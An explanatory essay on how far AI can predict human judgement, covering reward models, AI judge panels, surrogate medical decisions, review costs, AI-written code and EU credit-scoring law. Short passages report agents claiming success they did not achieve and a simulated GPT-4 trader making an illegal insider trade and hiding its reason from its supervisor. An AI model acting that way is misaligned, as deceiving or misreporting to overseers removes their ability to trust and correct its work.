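In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, the Columbia economist Prat (2019) argues that judgement is a different kind of problem, which "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data." Prat's example is university admissions. An algorithm trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades. But the university doesn't know how admitting people with high grades affects its long-term aims, which depend on whether its graduates turn out to be inspiring, successful and ethical. Prat would look for the answer in theory and qualitative research.

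Goldfarb remembers Prat's comment as nearly the opposite of what Prat published. In a 2026 interview with Justified Posteriors, he credited Prat with the idea that "with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment", after which people "move up the stack" to other questions.

Both claims can be true if Goldfarb's is about the payoffs people act on and Prat's is about the payoffs they ought to act on. A university's records show which applicants its admissions officers chose from among those with similar predicted grades, and an AI could learn from this what the officers value. But the records don't show whether the officers were right about what serves the university.

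Goldfarb described someone who built AI tools for a large healthcare organisation five years ago. Now 20 or more people a week offer him a finished tool, and he chooses one or two. To choose, he has to know which decisions his colleagues will give up and who could block a change. Goldfarb accepted that an AI might do this in principle but thought it was a long way off.

Kevin Bryan, another economist at Toronto, said in a later interview with Justified Posteriors that judgement is "a sliding scale." How much someone dislikes getting wet is a payoff, but an AI that watches their face in light and heavy rain can predict it. Bryan thinks judgement is still "pretty binding" because the major language models store a few memories about each user but aren't retrained for each one. He thinks fitting AI into organisations is a bigger problem.

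Bryan's explanation depends on how companies currently run their models. A bank that knows its payoffs can type them into the instructions without retraining the model. His point applies better to payoffs that nobody has written down.

### Learning from comparisons

For years, AI developers have been training models on a large scale to predict human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to fit a reward model that scores any answer, and trained the language model to produce answers with high scores.

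*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, derives the formula that links scores to choices:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

| How far A's score is above B's | Predicted chance that a person prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Adding five points to every score doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the differences between scores.

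In the last stage, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when the language model drifted too far from its earlier behaviour. Without this penalty, training can push the language model towards answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

A reward model learns which answers people choose, and those choices depend on both their predictions and their payoffs. Someone may prefer an answer because they think it is true, or because they care more than others do about politeness. This is the same problem as with overrides earlier, since many combinations of belief and payoff lead to the same choice.

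The scores also reflect how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much the choice matters. Suppose a bank is training a model to write letters about missed repayments. When two letters differ only in tone, 95% of people choose the friendlier one. When they differ only in whether the repayment date is correct, 60% choose the correct one and the rest don't check. The formula gives friendliness a lead of 2.9 points and the correct date a lead of 0.4. If the two leads simply add up, a friendly letter with the wrong date will outscore a curt letter with the right one, however much trouble the wrong date causes.

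### Whose judgement the model learns

InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Usually only one person labelled each comparison, so the data rarely showed where the contractors disagreed.

The contractors were also following instructions from OpenAI's researchers, who told them to reward humility and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. During training, the researchers asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the model was tested against different priorities from the ones it had learned. The researchers write that they are not claiming that they, the contractors or OpenAI's customers are the right source of preferences.

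*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models, mostly from about 2023, with US opinion surveys covering 60 demographic groups. Some models were closer to public opinion than others, but they tended to favour the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that prompting could correct these biases.

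Newer reward models also have biases that their developers presumably didn't intend. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested one of them on pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, with the same answer to both. The model systematically scored the answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

Prompting can steer a chatbot's judgement. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports a case in which GPT-4, asked to take a health insurer's perspective, gave a scientifically grounded reason to deny a patient care, although the patient and the facts had not changed. What looks like the AI's judgement may therefore be the prompt writer's, so a reviewer needs to know who wrote the prompt.

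### AI judges

Organisations increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models, and developers use the grades for training. Testing these AI judges usually means checking how often they agree with people, so it also tests how well AI predicts human judgement.

How well AI agrees with experts varies by field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement in many settings, though it depended on the task, the marking scheme and the model. In law, *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an AI judge with four experts on 50 appeal cases. Their agreement on one categorical question had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that its AI judges did not agree reliably with a legal expert on a sample of 30 documents. *EuroExec*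 (2026) tested leading models on decision tasks for European executives and found that they fell short of expert judgement.

A judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

On subjective questions, AI judges sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes this as a consistent pattern in earlier research. For example, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. The AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The sample is small, so the AI judge's true rate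 could plausibly be from 54% to 80%.

An AI can get this result without having better judgement than the experts. Suppose that in every pair of reports, 70% of experts prefer the same one. Two experts picked at random will agree 58% of the time, which is 0.7² + 0.3². An AI that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random expert 70% of the time. It will disagree with the minority every time, even if those experts have noticed something important.

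### Nine judges and two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether using several AI judges catches the mistakes of any one of them. The judges were nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct.

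If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

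All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Disagreement between the judges is still useful for choosing what to review. The panel made about 280 mistakes, and about 251 of them were on pairs where the judges disagreed. People who reviewed only those pairs would see about 90% of the mistakes, but they would have to read 68% of all the pairs. To find the other mistakes, they would have to review some unanimous verdicts too.

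Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Kohli made this estimate by drawing labels at random from the pooled answers, so it doesn't track individual people's errors.

More recent models are more accurate, but their errors are at least as similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the judge has to pick the better answer:

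| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Equivalent independent votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those five and six leading models | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row come from different companies, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mixing in weaker models made the panel more independent without making it more accurate than those three. An organisation should therefore choose a panel by testing it on cases with trusted answers, and shouldn't treat three matching verdicts as three separate checks.

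The leading models did worse on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human preferences about safety. The same three judges matched the human label 71% of the time on average, and their majority did so 68% of the time. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from disagreement among people.

### What a patient would have wanted

Medicine has a harder version of the problem when patients can't speak for themselves. Doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, but researchers have proposed that an AI could predict it instead. An early proposal relied on demographic data. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed using a language model to infer the patient's values from material written by or about them. They hope it would be more accurate, on average, than relatives.

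Personalised prediction seems more promising. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites an experiment in which a language model learned to predict how individual people would rate text. Giving the model the raters' demographics did not improve its predictions.

Researchers could test such a system on people who can still answer, by comparing their answers with the AI's predictions and their relatives' guesses. But that would test what people expect to want if they were ill. Someone who is ill may feel differently, and many of the patients who matter most for this question will never be able to say so.

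People may not have settled preferences that an AI could predict. Bundorf and Polyakova (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 3*, apply the distinction between prediction and judgement to healthcare and note that patients often don't have well-formed preferences about the outcomes of treatment. Part of a doctor's work is to help patients form them.

Bundorf and Polyakova see problems with two common kinds of automated advice. One recommends whatever satisfied similar people, which assumes that those people chose well. Bundorf and Polyakova argue that people who choose well wouldn't need advice. The other kind imitates an expert, which replaces the patient's preferences with the expert's. They expect AI to complement many doctors as long as it is poor at predicting what patients want.

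They presented these arguments at a conference in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. A current chatbot can ask a patient questions and explain what each outcome would be like, so it doesn't have to rely on similar patients or copy an expert. They could not have tested whether such a chatbot would help patients form their own preferences or nudge them towards preferences it learned in training.

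### Five proposed limits

Agrawal and colleagues proposed three limits on turning judgement into prediction: rare events, privacy, and workers who don't want to train their replacements. Goldfarb later added changing tastes and outcomes that nobody sees.

Rare events give an AI few examples to learn from. The economists' example is presidential elections, which happen only every four years. This limit is weaker now that models can apply what they learned in one setting to another. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but it could follow instructions in other languages, although it often replied in English. But a bank can't measure how well an AI judges a kind of crisis that has happened only twice. Goldfarb thinks people will still have to decide whether a rare disaster would be bad enough to prepare for.

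An AI can learn less about people who refuse to share their data. Other people's data can fill some of the gap, so the AI may still be able to predict their judgement, but the prediction will be less personal. A patient who kept her letters private may not have wanted a hospital to read them to guess her wishes.

When people's aims change, the output of a model trained on their old decisions will still reflect the old aims. In the earlier case, the bank doubles the cost of refusing an honest payment to 40, so its threshold rises to 18.2%. An AI trained on its analysts' past decisions will still refuse a payment with a 14% chance of fraud. The expected loss is now 34.4 from refusing and 25.2 from approving, so each such refusal costs the bank 9.2 on average. Retraining would fix this, but someone has to tell the developers that the payoffs have changed.

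Nobody sees what would have happened after a different decision. Prat adds that people respond to the algorithm. Fraudsters change their methods and applicants hire consultants, so past data can't show what will happen under a new system. Prat would instead use a model of how people react. When Goldfarb raised the problem of unseen outcomes, podcast host Andrey Fradkin replied that humans have it too, and Goldfarb agreed. These problems are therefore a reason to run experiments. They favour human reviewers only if those reviewers can predict people's reactions better than the AI can.

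Workers who expect a machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. OpenAI avoided this difficulty by paying contractors to compare answers. A bank could do the same if outsiders understood its customers well enough, but it may most want the judgement of its own analysts. It could collect their overrides without asking, although analysts who know this might stop overriding or override at random. If the bank promised that analysts wouldn't lose their jobs because of the data, and they believed it, the data would probably be better.

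None of the five makes it impossible to predict judgement. Several make it hard to know how good the predictions are.

### Predicting a choice and having the right to make it

Even a perfect prediction of how every citizen will vote wouldn't entitle anyone to cancel the election. Hill separates four functions that the word "judgement" can blur together. The table applies them to a patient who can't speak for herself:

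| Function | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What is likely to be true or to happen | Whether she would have refused the treatment |
| Evaluation | How something measures up to a criterion | Whether the treatment meets the goals in her care plan |
| Organisational judgement | Which grounds matter and what to conclude from them | How much weight to give her old letters and her family's account |
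| Authorisation | Whether the grounds are sufficient for someone with decision rights to act | Whether the hospital may stop treatment |

Organisational judgement includes deciding what evidence to trust as well as working out payoffs. Hill allows that automated systems may exercise this judgement too, including by setting some criteria themselves. An AI could suggest an answer in every row, but producing a good answer to the last question doesn't give the AI, or whoever runs it, the right to act on that answer.

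Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes how a prediction could gain that authority by accident when a family believes their mother's treatment no longer fits her values, but the AI predicts that she would want it. Earp and colleagues intend the prediction to be voluntary and only one part of the decision. But courts have given priority to what the patient would have chosen over what others think is best for her, so doctors might feel bound by the prediction, whether or not the law requires them to follow it.

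If the mother could speak, her answer would settle the question even if the AI had predicted something else. The prediction is useful only as evidence of her wishes, and her family's account is also evidence of them. A hospital should decide how to weigh the two before a case comes up.

### What is left for a reviewer

When AI predicts payoffs well, it can remove the reason for reviewing a case. In the earlier example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank 5 for most customers but 305 for the 5% who would be stranded. If the bank can't tell the two groups apart and a payment has a 10% chance of fraud, an analyst who finds out which group the customer is in saves the bank an average of 12.8, and the review costs 3.

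Now suppose an AI uses travel bookings to identify 90% of the customers who would be stranded, with no false alarms. The bank approves their payments and refuses the others. An analyst can save only 1.3 per payment by finding the customers the AI missed, so the review is no longer worth its cost. It becomes worthwhile again if the AI finds fewer than about 77% of the customers who would be stranded. Analysts can therefore stop asking every customer, but they should ask a random sample of those whose payments the bank refused, to check the 90% figure.

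As with overrides, the analysts should record their own view before they see the AI's. They should also see the original evidence. Hill points out that if a summary leaves out an important qualification, adding more evaluators who read only the summary won't restore it.

Cheap evaluation may also give people more to review. Hill suggests that a firm that used to check 10% of its transactions might check them all. If the firm has 10,000 transactions a day and used to refer 5% of those it checked to people, they reviewed 50 a day. If better AI checks every transaction and refers only 1%, they will review 100. Checking text, code and the actions of AI agents has its own costs.

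The people who set the bank's payoffs have the most work left, because they have to notice when the AI is correctly predicting a judgement the bank should no longer make. If analysts have always been too quick to refuse payments from a certain neighbourhood, an AI that learned from them will agree with them almost every time, and so will a reviewer trained by the same analysts. To find the problem, the bank would have to ask the customers whose payments it refused.

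## Reviewing text, code and the actions of AI agents

A fraud model gives the bank a probability, and the bank applies its payoffs before acting. A drafted contract or a change to a program already contains choices. In the notation used for the card payment, the reviewer sees only the chosen action x, not the probabilities or payoffs behind it.

Goldfarb, one of the economists who proposed the split between prediction and judgement, told Justified Posteriors that he "did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems." *Prediction Machines* discussed machine translation, but many of its examples of disruption were in areas such as driving and radiology. He now thinks the book put too little emphasis on its point that people find unexpected uses for whatever becomes cheap. The book advised starting by looking for an organisation's prediction problems, but people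 no longer use AI that way.

A language model still predicts, in the sense that it uses existing text to produce missing text. But it predicts roughly what a competent writer would put next, so when it drafts a contract, its prediction includes a judgement about how much risk the client should bear.

### Taking a contract clause apart

Suppose a shop is buying payment software, and its law firm asks an AI to draft a clause about breakdowns. The AI writes: "The supplier backs up all data every night and will restore service within 48 hours of any failure. If it does not, it will pay the shop no more than three months' fees."

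| Part of the clause | What it contains | Review it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Backs up all data every night | A factual claim | A comparison with the supplier's backup records, which software could do |
| Within 48 hours | A forecast that the supplier can manage it, and a choice about how much delay to accept | An engineer looks at past repair times, and the shop works out what a day without payments would cost |
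| Any failure | A forecast of how a court would read the words if the shop caused the failure | A lawyer who knows the case law |
| No more than three months' fees | A choice to protect the supplier at the shop's expense | The shop decides, with its lawyer's advice |

The 48-hour promise combines a prediction and a judgement. Suppose the supplier has repaired 80% of past failures within 24 hours and 95% within 48. A 24-hour promise would suit the shop better, but the supplier would charge more for it and break it one time in five. The draft sets the promise at 48 hours without mentioning this trade-off. A lawyer who confirms that the supplier can usually meet that deadline has checked the prediction, but not whether 48 hours is the right choice for the shop. To separate the two, much as a fraud score does, the firm could ask the AI for the repair times and a few alternative promises, and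 let the shop choose.

The clause also doesn't cover what happens if the supplier loses the shop's data. Checking each phrase won't reveal this gap. Finding it takes opportunity judgement, and a lawyer may be more likely to notice it if they list what the shop needs before reading the draft.

Dividing a document into parts lets a firm send each part to whoever can check it most cheaply. It also shows how small error rates add up. If a contract has 50 parts, each part is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole contract is right only 61% of the time. Somebody still has to read the parts together. For example, a supplier's 48-hour promise to a shop is worth little if another part of the contract means that breaking it costs the supplier almost nothing.

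Code can contain the same kind of choice. Suppose an AI updates the bank's payment software and adds a line that approves a payment whenever the fraud model takes too long to respond. The bank no longer applies a decision threshold to those payments, but the program passes all its tests, and an engineer looking for bugs might see nothing wrong. The bank should ask for a separate list of such defaults and send it to whoever sets its payoffs.

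### When checking costs less than doing the work

Let q be the probability that the AI's work is usable, c the cost of checking it, and h the cost of a person doing the task without AI. If the person checks the work and redoes it whenever it fails, the expected cost is c + (1 − q)h. Leaving aside the AI's running costs, using it pays when

c + (1 − q)h < h

which simplifies to

c < qh

If a contract costs $400 to draft and $100 to check, the AI is worth using when more than 25% of its drafts are usable. At 80%, the expected cost is $180 per contract.

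This condition assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose it catches only a share d of them, and each failure that gets through costs L. The expected cost is then c + (1 − q)[dh + (1 − d)L], and using the AI pays when

c < qh − (1 − q)(1 − d)(L − h)

For the $400 contract with a $100 check, this gives:

| Drafts that are usable | Failures that the check catches | The AI pays if a missed failure costs less than |
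|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | No limit |
| 80% | 90% | $11,400 |
| 80% | 70% | $4,070 |
| 95% | 90% | $56,400 |
| 95% | 60% | $14,400 |

A modest drop in detection matters a lot when mistakes are expensive, and it can cancel most of the benefit of a better AI. If 80% of drafts are usable and lawyers catch 90% of the failures, 2% of contracts go out with a defect. If 95% are usable but lawyers catch only 60% of the failures, 2% still go out with a defect. Something like this could happen in practice, since recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on each application when they had the more accurate of two imperfect AI systems.

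The formula is biased against the AI because it assumes that people working alone make no mistakes. If lawyers working alone make the same costly mistake in 1% of contracts, the limit rises from $11,400 to about $19,000.

### OpenAI's figures for checking time

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) puts measurements into the simpler version of this formula. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, written by experts with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts compared AI models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

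On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has released, doing a task took an expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. Since a review took 27% as long as doing the task, an AI had to succeed more than about 27% of the time to save any. The researchers counted a success only when experts rated the AI's work better than the human's:

| Model | AI's work rated better | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with one attempt, a review and a redo if it fails |
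|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o would have slowed the experts down, and GPT-5 would have saved them 44 minutes per task. Current models would do better. But if experts still spent 109 minutes reviewing each piece of work, even an AI that never failed would make them only about 3.6 times as fast.

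The results also depend on what counts as usable. When other experts reviewed the work that had lost to a human's, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker, and they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If a firm accepted all the work not rated bad or catastrophic, at least 82% of GPT-5's work would be usable, and the average time per task would fall from 360 minutes to about 185. Lowering the standard this far saves more time than replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5. Someone has to judge how good the work must be, given the payoffs, before anyone can measure q.

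Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or at most 1.8% of all its work, as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 saved $54 on the average task, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, the saving would disappear once each missed mistake cost about $30,000.

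The 109-minute figure may not apply to ordinary work either. It comes from experts comparing the AI's work with a human's. Lawyers with a single draft have less to read but no second version to help them spot its faults. Experts also agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons, so two reviewers might disagree about whether to redo a piece of work. The tasks also came with full instructions, which take time to write, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length.

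When GPT-5 can try again after a failure, its calculated speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.39 times. The calculation uses the same 39% chance of success for every new attempt, although an AI that fails at a task once may well fail at it again. That would lower the speed-up, but the researchers expect experts to raise it by improving their instructions after each failure and getting quicker at reviewing.

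### How long an error stays hidden

Catalini and colleagues measure the cost of checking differently. In their model, it is

reviewer's wage × feedback delay ÷ reviewer's experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out how good a result is. It might be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, or years for an investment in a new company. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an expert can often predict the outcome. But experts are also paid more, so a reviewer with twice the experience and three times the wage raises that cost by half.

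The formula treats the whole delay as if it were paid reviewing time. Catalini and colleagues justify this by counting the time the reviewer remains liable for an undetected error. It seems clearer to use c for reading time and L for the damage that builds up during the delay. A lawyer might check the shop's liability cap in ten minutes, but it could be five years before a breakdown shows that the cap was too low. GDPval measures only c, while Catalini and colleagues combine c and L without measuring either.

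Their model does explain why a firm might use work that nobody has checked. Suppose 95% of the contracts an AI drafts for a law firm are usable, and a missed failure costs $10,000 in total. If a $100 check catches every failure, checking every contract and redoing the failures costs an average of $120 per contract. Without the check, the expected loss is $500. But if clients bear $8,000 of the damage and the firm bears $2,000, the firm expects to lose only $100 without a check. It saves $20 by not checking, and each client faces an expected loss of $400. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that AI does cheaply but that people can't check at an acceptable cost.

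An AI checker would be cheaper than a human reviewer, but if it has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, it will miss the same errors, as Kohli's panels of AI judges did.

Checking may also become harder over time. In Catalini and colleagues' model, people gain experience at a rate that depends on education multiplied by practice, so no amount of education makes up for having no practice. If the two have equal weights, cutting practice by three quarters halves the rate. A firm that gives all its first drafts to AI saves money now, but its junior lawyers may not learn to spot a bad liability cap. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated work as a replacement. It is unclear how well that would train reviewers, because the model assumes a value for how realistic the simulation is.

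### Using a model's own uncertainty

People could skip many checks if an AI reliably marked its doubtful answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures one part of this ability with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis published the October figures below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and the November figure in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*:

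| Model | Effort setting | Month in 2026 | Guessed when it lacked the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | October | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 50 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 50, the first model guesses on 59% and the second on 4%, and they decline the rest. A firm sends the declined questions to people and uses the models' answers unchecked. With the first model, people get about 20 questions, and about 30 wrong answers go through. With the second, people get 48 questions, and 2 wrong answers go through. The second model creates more than twice as much work for reviewers, but they see nearly all of the questions it can't answer correctly.

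A low guessing rate isn't enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon didn't get its low rate that way. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranks the model level with GPT-6 Astra on its overall index and attributes the gains partly to fewer hallucinations. But a highly capable model may still not give a useful signal. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the same index in November, but its guessing rate was 59%.

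The test uses questions with known answers, so it provides little evidence of whether a model would flag a debatable liability cap. Models have also been poor at judging whether they can complete a whole task. In the interview with Bryan on Justified Posteriors, Fradkin said AI was "poorly calibrated" about this in a test he had written. Bryan considered it a well-known weakness but saw no reason developers couldn't fix it.

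An organisation can check how reliable a model's confidence is by grouping past outputs according to the confidence the model gave them and counting how many in each group turned out to be usable. The fact-checking study calibrated GPT-4o's probabilities in a similar way. This works for routine tasks with quick results, but a law firm that drafts ten unusual contracts a year will never have enough cases.

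### Checking what an agent did

An agent may take hundreds of actions, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages, before it reports that it has finished. Reading the report is the quickest way to check the work, but it isn't a safe one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise," describes a test of whether agents could discover a machine-learning technique as useful as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

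Agents can also leave out what a supervisor most needs to know. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal insider trade and hid the real reason for it from its supervisor. GPT-4 is a very old model, but the experiment shows why reviewers need the record of actions and independent test results as well as the agent's summary.

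The best time to check an agent's work depends on which of its actions people can undo. Suppose the bank uses an agent to refund customers who paid a fee by mistake. The agent looks up accounts, draws up a list and sends the money. Before it does, a mistake on the list takes only time to correct, which is h in the formula. Afterwards the bank may not get the money back, so the mistake costs L. A reviewer who approves every account lookup will have less attention for the list. The bank would do better to have the reviewer check the list and the total once, just before payment, and to set a limit on each refund that the agent can't exceed.

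That review should include the rule the agent used to decide who had paid by mistake. The agent may have calculated every refund correctly under a rule that excludes customers who complained late, but the bank rather than the agent should decide whether to exclude them.

### How much AI-written code people review

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, and that developers review the result. The share is probably lower elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* cites a Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

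AI still depends on people, even though it writes most of the code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development, but that people remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

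The figures of 75% and 88% are compatible, because an engineer who tells an agent what to build and corrects its plan has steered a change that AI wrote. Steering also differs from review in that people often give their judgement before the work begins, when changing direction takes little effort. The other 12% of changes may still have been reviewed, since a person can approve a change without having steered it.

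None of these figures measures how many defects reviewers catch, and neither would approval rates. Suppose an engineer approves 95 out of 100 changes. If 10 of the 100 have serious defects, at least 5 defective changes got through, even if all 5 rejected changes were defective. If only 2 have defects, none may have got through. A company could learn more by planting known defects in a few changes and counting how many its engineers find.

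Faster coding also shifts the work towards review. Suppose a change used to take three hours to write and one hour to review. If AI makes the writing six times as fast, the whole job drops from four hours to an hour and a half, which is only 2.7 times as fast, and review takes two thirds of the time instead of a quarter. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts a similar problem in science, where researchers will have to validate many AI-generated ideas and keep peer review going.

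A company can relieve the bottleneck by applying the cost condition to each kind of change. An automated test may be enough for a spelling correction on a help page, where L is tiny. The line that approves payments when the fraud model is slow is worth an hour of an engineer's review, because L is large and no test will catch it.

### Choosing a supplier

An organisation that buys an AI model also gets the developer's judgement. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that choosing a vendor means delegating to the model's developer a lot of values, in the sense of "knowing what matters". The law firm's drafting assistant might favour cautious wording because its developer rewarded caution during training, and every contract would then reflect a preference that neither the firm nor its clients chose.

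Goldfarb advises organisations to decide which outcomes they want before they talk to vendors, who will otherwise persuade them to want the outcomes the product delivers. An organisation then has to decide whether to adapt the model only enough to block unacceptable outputs or to try to make every output fit its own values. Adapting the model can save reviewers from making the same correction in every draft.

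### Fitting AI into an organisation

Bryan told Justified Posteriors that the fundamental obstacle to getting value from AI is "the organizational integration problem", and that the three economists would now agree. He thinks the split between prediction and judgement is no longer the main difficulty. One reason is that organisations are now applying AI to more complex work, where their own structure gets in the way.

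He describes adoption as a sequence. Individuals first use a technology for tasks they already do, as when a programmer uses AI to write code. Organisations then use it for their existing tasks, which is harder because they have to change their procedures. Later they take on new tasks that the technology has made worthwhile, and eventually tasks that also require suppliers or regulators to change. Bryan said he hadn't come across a large established organisation that had taken on an important new task in this way.

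This is one economist's impression from talking to organisations, not a measurement. It also overlaps with the argument of Catalini and colleagues, because deciding who checks what is part of organising the work. But the two views lead to different advice. A law firm whose drafts are piling up should hire more reviewers or give them better tools if checking is the constraint, but extra reviewers will not help much if the constraint is organisation and every contract waits for the same partner's signature. The firm could find out which it is by adding a reviewer for a month and seeing whether contracts reach clients sooner.

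## How laws separate a prediction from a decision

Organisations can't always choose who checks an AI's output, because several laws require a person to make certain decisions. These laws mostly let software supply information but limit the decisions it can make alone, which is close to the economists' split between prediction and judgement. They work less well when the person who is supposed to decide simply follows the prediction.

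### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it, or the person explicitly agrees.

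SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies these predictions to lenders as scores. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, because of a SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA described its method in outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied.

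SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions. In the notation used for the card payment, SCHUFA provided p, and each lender used its own payoffs to choose an action.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender had made a decision, the lender would have had to explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain.

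Under the ruling, the same score could be a decision if a lender follows it automatically, but only information if the lender treats it as one fact among many. SCHUFA can't tell which it is from its own records, because that depends on who has real authority at the lender.

A lender's decisions can match a score even if the lender doesn't rely on it. Suppose loan officers refuse 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores. They may be following the score, or they may have seen the same unpaid debts in the applicants' files. The lender could find out by hiding the score for a random sample of applications. If officers still refuse 90 out of 100 low-scoring applicants, the score makes little difference. If they refuse only 50, the score changes the decision in nearly half of these cases.

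According to Michalsons, a South African law firm, the Court of Justice sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides a valid exception for credit scoring.

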